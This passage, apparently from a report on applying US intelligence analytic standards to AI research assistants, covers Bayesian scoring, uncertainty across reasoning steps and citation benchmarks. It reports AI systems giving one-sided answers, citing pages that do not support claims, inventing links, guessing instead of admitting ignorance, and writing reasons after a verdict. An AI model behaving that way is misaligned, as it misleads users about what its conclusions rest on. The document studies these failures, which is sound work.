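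Advocates may not help. Presenting three articles for each side makes a lopsided body of evidence look balanced, which slowed learning in the simulation with the fair journalist. A judge may also reward the better arguer, and stronger models are more persuasive.

A critic with a narrower task seems more promising. For example, it could look for a missing hypothesis or check whether a page supports the row that cites it. The assistant can check such objections against the page, so it doesn't have to decide which argument is better. Ideally, the critic would be a different model and would not see the assistant's conclusion.

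### Reasons written after the verdict

A language model writes its answer in order, so if it states a verdict first, the reasons that follow cannot have produced it. Reasons written first may not have produced the verdict either, because the model may already favor an answer and write reasons that lead to it. People, such as the British analysts whose conclusions did not match their own matrices, may do the same.

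*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) provides some indirect evidence from *Prophet Arena*, a forecasting test. A language model scored other models' forecasts on five aspects of their reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same score for extracting evidence, but their scores differed by 0.95 points for how well they combined it and by 0.30 for whether the forecast followed from the reasoning. So two models can start from equally good evidence and still reach forecasts of different quality.

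The assistant can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing the evidence. If the model attributes its answer to the two late licenses, the assistant can remove them and run the analysis again. If the probability stays at 81 percent, the explanation was wrong. The test is simpler when software calculates the result from the cells, because the calculation is then the actual reason for the result. The model could still have chosen scores to fit a verdict it had already produced, so the calls that fill in the cells should not include that verdict.

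### A matrix or a probability calculation

Adding up scores can give the same result as Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihoods, because multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A matrix of scores would give the right odds if each point always represented the same likelihood ratio. Suppose a one-point difference between two hypotheses means that the evidence is twice as likely under one as under the other. If the first hypothesis totals 4 and the second totals 1, the evidence favors the first by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. A scale that runs only from "strongly against" to "strongly for" doesn't specify what ratio a point represents.

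More elaborate formulas can make this worse. Aperstein and colleagues have the model choose indicators, such as late licenses, and rate from −1 to 1 how strongly each one implies each hypothesis. Another score, A, runs from 0 to 1 and records how clearly an article shows the indicator. The formula multiplies these numbers by a weight, which is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses. With two hypotheses rated I₁ and I₂, the amount that one article and one indicator add to the first hypothesis's lead works out as

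A × (I₁ − I₂)³ / 4

Because of the cube, an indicator with ratings of 1 and −1 counts 64 times as much as one with ratings of 0.5 and 0. The weights are meant to emphasize evidence that separates the hypotheses, but they nearly erase weak evidence, which can be decisive when there is enough of it. An article that shows no sign of an indicator adds zero, so the formula also ignores the absence of evidence. It adds up all the articles, so ten copies of one story count ten times.

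Alternatively, the model can estimate likelihoods and a program can apply Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses a related design for experimental data. The language model proposes explanations in mathematical form, and numerical software calculates how well each one predicts the results. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis consists of a short description and a computer program, and gains weight if the program's output matches the evidence.

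Both designs make it harder to make excuses for a favorite theory, because each hypothesis has to make definite predictions. Suppose that if a staff shortage explains the late licenses, there is a 60 percent chance that the delay will be two weeks. A secret policy could produce any delay from 0 to 19 weeks with equal probability, so the chance of two weeks under that explanation is 5 percent. If the delay turns out to be two weeks, the evidence favors the staff shortage by 12 to 1, although both explanations are consistent with it.

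Few political questions come with a program that predicts the evidence, so the likelihoods would usually be the model's guesses. *Analytica* (2026) partly remedies this by breaking each hypothesis into smaller ones that agents can check by searching or running code, then giving each smaller one a degree of belief such as 0.7. An agent might find out how many licenses ran late before previous restrictions, which is a better basis for a likelihood than the model's impression.

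Small errors in the likelihoods can compound into a large one. Suppose a model overstates every likelihood ratio in favor of restrictions by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because it has read many alarming articles about trade. After ten pieces of evidence, the odds are too high by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. If the errors were the same size but independent, they would partly cancel, and the odds would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6. A user's stated preference could easily cause the larger error, since it may push every estimate the same way.

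Dependence between pieces of evidence causes a similar problem. The software in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* assumes that results are independent once the explanation is known, which may be reasonable in a controlled experiment. That assumption would be badly wrong for copied news articles, so the rows have to be grouped by origin first.

Developers can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to study how pressure from users affects a model's reasoning. The researchers ask the model for its starting probability, the likelihoods and its revised probability, then compare the revised probability with the one they calculate from the other answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes the same comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using questions about whether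 a man or a woman is a hospital's doctor or its nurse. But a model with bad likelihoods can still pass this test if its arithmetic is right.

The two designs therefore need different checks. A user can trust a matrix only if its scores stay the same when the wording changes, mean the same thing in every row, and lead to the stated conclusion. Even then, the matrix ranks the explanations but doesn't give their probabilities. The calculation requires roughly correct likelihoods, evidence grouped by origin, and a basis for the starting probability, such as how often the ministry has imposed restrictions.

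The calculation is harder to get right but easier to test. Nobody can check whether a late license deserves +2, but developers can compare an estimate that 60 percent of traders would have late licenses before a restriction with what happened before earlier restrictions. They can also replay past questions, as Zlotnick proposed for analysts, and compare the system's probabilities with the outcomes. Where no such record exists, the assistant could give a range for each likelihood and report the ranking only if it holds across those ranges.

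## Telling decision makers what a conclusion rests on

Even a sound estimate can mislead readers who don't know what it rests on. People at the CIA knew that Curveball's evidence was weak, but their doubts apparently never reached Secretary Powell. The agency also issued some reports in the 1980s and 1990s without readers learning that Moscow might control the sources, though people at the agency knew. American intelligence agencies now have written rules about what a report must tell its readers. Most AI research assistants don't have to follow such rules, and tests suggest that they would often break them.

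### What the directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the first versions of two directives in 2007, two years after the commission's report on Iraq. The current Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning and writing. Under it, an analyst has to:

- describe how good the sources are, including their access, their motives and the chance of deception
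- separate information from assumptions and judgments
- state how likely a judgment is and how much confidence the analyst has in its basis, and explain why
- assess plausible alternatives, and name future signs that would make them more or less likely.

If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under this rule, the analysts who counted tanker trucks in Iraq would have had to state their assumption that the trucks meant chemical weapons. The directive also requires analysts to explain any change from earlier judgments. It forbids avoiding difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a report that hedges everything also breaks the rules.

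ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered note for each judgment that depends on a source. The note should point to the most original source available. Analysts should preferably describe a source's strengths and weaknesses in the main text. If they cite something that may change, such as a web page, their agency has to keep a record of it for at least a year. The directive also "strongly" encourages, but doesn't require, a source summary statement. This short assessment of all the sources together covers how strong they are, which ones matter most, and where they agree or conflict.

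These rules address weak sources better than selection bias. Under Directive 206, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists and may not add references solely to show how widely they searched. This saves readers time, but a report can then meet the citation rules without revealing what the analyst found and left out. Under Directive 203, analysts should also address important gaps in their information, which partly makes up for this. An AI assistant can go further by linking to its search log.

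ODNI has made only technical changes to Directive 203 since 2015. One strengthened the position of the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, and another requires annual training. There is no sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows amendments to several other directives in 2025 but none to 203. However, the list is weak evidence that 203 was left unchanged, because it omits the earlier changes too.

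The rules for public sources have changed more. A 2024 standard, numbered 206-01, sets out how analysts should cite social media posts and document their use of AI tools, according to Pangea Research. Jason Barrett, the agencies' open-source executive, called it "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

### Likelihood and confidence

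Directive 203 gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and asks them not to mix the sets.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

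Some of these bands are too wide for a practical decision. Suppose a manufacturer can spend $1 million on extra stock of the metal, and would otherwise lose $1.5 million if restrictions were imposed. Buying makes sense if the probability of restrictions is above 67 percent. "Likely" covers probabilities both above and below that threshold, so the manufacturer needs a numerical estimate.

Confidence describes how good the basis for an estimate is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Suppose restrictions followed in 60 of 100 past periods when licenses ran late. An analyst would put the chance of restrictions at 60 percent, and would do the same if the record were only 3 of 5 periods. But five more such periods without restrictions would lower the first estimate to 57 percent and the second to 30 percent. The second estimate deserves less confidence because a little new evidence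 can change it a lot.

Someone who reads "we have high confidence that restrictions are likely" may conclude that restrictions are nearly certain. The directive therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They could instead write: "Restrictions are likely. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it depends on two exporters." The October 2002 estimate would have read very differently if it had included a similar statement about its dependence on Curveball.

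### Whether analysts comply and readers understand

Outsiders have little evidence on compliance. ODNI evaluates hundreds of reports from across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress every year. The philosopher van Gelder (2019) observed that the document describing its rating scale did not seem to be public. He asked whether the scale is reliable, meaning that different raters would give a report the same score, and valid, meaning that better reports get higher scores. Raters score nine things, including accuracy, which they usually can't judge until later events show whether the analyst was right.

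In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an insider calls the likelihood scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult it, meaning less than 30 percent of the time. This estimate is an impression, but its wording illustrates the problem, because "quite unlikely" is not on the scale and "less than 30 percent" covers two of its bands and part of a third.

Readers have long misunderstood such words. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but a senior State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The Army captains in Samet's experiment disagreed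 almost as widely about "fairly reliable". An official table of terms probably helps only readers who have it in front of them, so an assistant should print the number next to the word.

The standards also require analysts to be independent of politics, but a written rule can't easily ensure that. In May 2025 Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, and his deputy. According to Just Security, the firings came within days of the release of an assessment that conflicted with the administration's position. An aide said the two had been "politicizing intelligence", and critics accused Gabbard's office of much the same thing.

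*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that such firings teach analysts to stay silent. If so, the harm would be hard to detect, because an analyst can describe a report's sources perfectly and still leave out an unwelcome judgment.

### How uncertainty gets lost between steps

Many conclusions depend on a chain of judgments. Suppose an argument has four steps, and each is 80 percent likely given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is

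0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A reader who sees four statements that each sound fairly safe may not notice that the whole argument is more likely to fail than to hold. The directive's terms also make this hard to see. Four steps that are each "likely" have a combined probability of 9 to 41 percent, so the chain is "unlikely" at best. Even four "very likely" steps may have a combined probability of only 41 percent.

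The words "given that the earlier ones are true" matter because if an analyst has instead judged each step separately at 80 percent, the probability that all four hold could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. It would be 80 percent if the steps were all true or all false together, and 20 percent if no two were ever false together.

A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. If restrictions have a 20 percent chance of happening even when the argument fails, their total probability is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 53 percent. An analyst who reported 41 percent would be too low, but much closer than one who reported 80 percent.

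AI research assistants can easily lose uncertainty this way, because many of them pass notes from one stage to the next. If a source says that late licenses "probably" reflect a new policy, the first stage might leave out "probably" in its note. The next stage receives only the note, so it treats the policy as a fact and looks for its consequences. To prevent this, each note should include a probability, the reason for it, and the earlier notes it depends on. Software can then multiply the probabilities along the chain.

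The final summary should also name the weakest step. If the four probabilities were 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, their product would be about 0.43, nearly the same as before, but the user would know to focus further research on the fourth step.

### One-sided answers and weak citations

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public AI search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions that leaned toward one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

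The researchers split each answer into statements and made two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the first grid they marked which sources each statement cited, and in the second they marked which sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In their worked example, four of seven citations were correct, so accuracy was 57 percent.

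The table shows the results for the five deep research modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports. All figures are percentages.

| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
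| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |

An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided if it did not include at least one statement for each side, and as overconfident if it was both one-sided and worded with the greatest confidence. A statement relevant to the question counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it up.

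Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided, even though they were never overconfident. Cautious wording is therefore a poor sign that an assistant has considered the alternatives, which is why the directive requires each separately. The leading questions partly explain the one-sidedness, since a user who asks why something can't work is asking for one side. But real users ask such questions too, and an answer needed only one sentence about the other side to pass.

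The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The text of *DeepTRACE* gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent, not 50.3, and GPT-5 Deep Research scores exactly 87.5 on three measures, which may be an error. A language model filled in the support grid, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human checkers. About 15 percent of the pages were unreadable, often because of paywalls, which could make a well-supported statement look unsupported.

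### Links that work but don't support the claim

Checking a citation means asking whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured all three for 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant. But how often the page supported the claim ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4 it was 48 percent, although only one of 2,159 checks on its links failed.

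A user who clicks a citation to check that the page is real and relevant will therefore usually be satisfied, even when the page doesn't support the claim.

This test was strict. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the test applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to support. Many of the failures were probably true statements with the wrong source, or none. They would still break Directive 206, because the reader couldn't trace them.

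Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two models could search or open pages. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the links stayed just as relevant. This is a problem because wider searching is one of the best defenses against selection bias. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to keep track of. Another possible explanation is that a model with many pages writes sentences that combine several of them, so no single page supports the whole sentence. It seems better to keep searching widely, but to split sentences that draw on several pages and check each sentence against its source before publishing.

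### Invented links

Some cited links are dead because the page never existed. To identify these, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They treated a page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and counted the link as invented if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some links they counted as invented may have once led to real pages.

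Among ten models from 2024 and 2025, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The Gemini system averaged 113 links per answer, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research system averaged 41 links, of which one or two were invented, so a long list of sources is not a sign of careful work.

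Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three later models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. The checker also couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

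But a link checker can't tell whether a page supports a claim. Palmieri and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. They mention one system with 96 percent citation accuracy, but find that most research in the field goes no further than drafting.

### Guessing when the evidence runs out

An assistant should also admit when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

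In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at high effort had the best overall score, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Fable answered the most questions correctly, 67 percent, so Astra must have lost fewer points to wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October, so later scores are not directly comparable with these.

The hallucination rate strongly affects how far a user can trust an answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first answers 60 percent of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so about 29 percent of its 84 answers are wrong. The second answers only 5 percent of the 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so about 3 percent of its 62 answers are wrong.

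A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model could achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. The test also measures recall, whereas a research assistant can look things up. It is most relevant when the pages an assistant has found don't contain a fact it needs, and it must either report the gap or fill it from memory.

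### Checking an assistant against the directives

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence staff, asks how to check a language model against these standards, specifically whether it is objective, whether it is independent of politics and whether readers can trace its claims to sources. It offers no answer, but it points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so one good report is little evidence that the model meets the standards consistently.

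*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) offers a partial answer. It adapts the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203 to AI systems and has people score a system from 0 to 3 on each. This is a reasonable way to find obvious weaknesses, but the scores depend on the raters' opinions, so van Gelder's questions apply here too. Some of the standards can be tested more directly.

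| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Traceable sources | Pick sentences at random and check whether the cited passage supports them |
| Independence | Ask the same question for users who want opposite answers, and compare the estimates |
| Stated likelihood | Collect the events that the assistant called 70 percent likely, and count how many happened |
| Alternatives | Add good evidence for a second explanation, and see whether the summary mentions it |
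| Explaining change | Repeat the question a week later, and check whether the assistant explains any difference |

The samples have to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If 15 of 20 sentences pass the first test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. If 225 of 300 pass, it is probably between 70 and 80 percent. For the last test, developers should first run the assistant several times on the same day to learn how much its answers vary without new evidence.

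Some intelligence educators also want agencies to adopt new rules. Analysts would mark which parts of a report came from an AI system and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would use several models along with human judgment, so that analysts don't all drift toward the same interpretation. They would also keep logs and investigate when an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake.

Marking AI contributions will become less informative as AI systems draft more of the text, because nearly every paragraph will carry the mark. Recording what the system did, such as choosing the sources, translating them or estimating a probability, would help more. Using several models is sensible, as long as the agency doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

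Investigating only mistakes would introduce selection bias into the audit. Suppose AI systems help with 80 percent of an agency's reports, and the error rate is 10 percent with or without AI. Then 80 percent of the mistakes will involve AI, and an auditor who sees only the mistakes may blame AI for them. The agency should also audit a random sample of reports that turned out well.

### A source statement for an AI assistant

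An assistant could adapt the agencies' source summary statement and add what they leave out about the search. On the export question, after exporter A has withdrawn his story, the statement might read:

> **Restrictions are likely (about 70 percent).** This is a low-confidence estimate that depends mainly on two exporters with late licenses, both interviewed by the same trade journal. Seven other pages report late licenses, but none adds another exporter whose claim still stands. The ministry denies planning restrictions, but it also denied two earlier ones shortly before announcing them. The estimate assumes that the journal chose these exporters for reasons other than their late licenses. If it chose them because of the delays, the probability could be as low as 20 percent. A staff shortage at the licensing office could also explain the delays. Three of twelve searches found late licenses,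 and the ministry's list of pending licenses is not public. Next month's import figures should raise the estimate to about 90 percent if imports fall sharply, or lower it to about 20 percent if they don't.

The first two paragraphs are the most important and would be enough for a minor question. The rest cover assumptions, alternatives and gaps, and show the user what to do next. She can ask the journal how it chose the exporters, or wait for the import figures if she has time.

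The assistant should generate as much of this statement as possible from its records. If it writes the statement from memory after finishing the summary, it may describe a search it never did. Software can count the queries and the separate origins, and it can recalculate the estimate without the journal's interviews. The language model then only has to turn these results into sentences.

### Whether anyone would read it

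A minister with forty documents to read may read only the first line of each. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues warn that long source lists tire users, so an assistant that adds more text to every answer could make this worse. Others may pass on a finding without its warning, as Air Force officials did when they summarized the CIA's doubtful report on Russian antiaircraft weapons.

People may also glance at the statement, see that it looks thorough, and trust the finding more than they should. Onweller and colleagues think that working, relevant links may already give users a false sense of trust. That is plausible, but they tested models rather than readers.

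Research on users offers only indirect guidance. *DeepTRACE* builds on an earlier usability study in which experts tried AI search systems on questions in their own fields and on matters of opinion. They identified 16 common failures and disliked answers that were both confident and one-sided. So people who know a subject notice some of these problems when they look closely, but the study doesn't show that a hurried reader would, or that a source statement would help.

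An assistant can at least make the most important warning hard to skip or remove by putting it in the finding itself, as in "Two exporters' late licenses suggest that restrictions are likely." Anyone who copies that sentence also copies its basis. Directive 206 similarly recommends that analysts who name a source in the text also describe it there.

The assistant could help readers check a report quickly by showing them five citations chosen at random, each next to the passage that is supposed to support it. If a quarter of the report's citations are bad, a reader who checks five will find at least one bad citation 76 percent of the time. If only one in twenty is bad, the reader will find one 23 percent of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the report is good.

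Statements about a finding's sources are more likely to reassure readers falsely when they are the same for strong and weak findings. If an assistant writes "based on a range of reliable sources" under 90 percent of its good findings and 90 percent of its bad ones, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers should ignore it. Developers can test for this by showing people only the statements and asking them to guess which findings turned out to be wrong.

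A randomized trial could measure how source statements affect decisions. Researchers would give readers some well-supported findings and some weak ones, attach source statements to half of them, and ask how much the readers would bet on each. The statements would be worth the reader's time if they lowered bets on the weak findings and left the others unchanged, but harmful if they raised bets on both kinds equally. The intelligence agencies have used source summary statements for years, so they could run this trial with their own readers.
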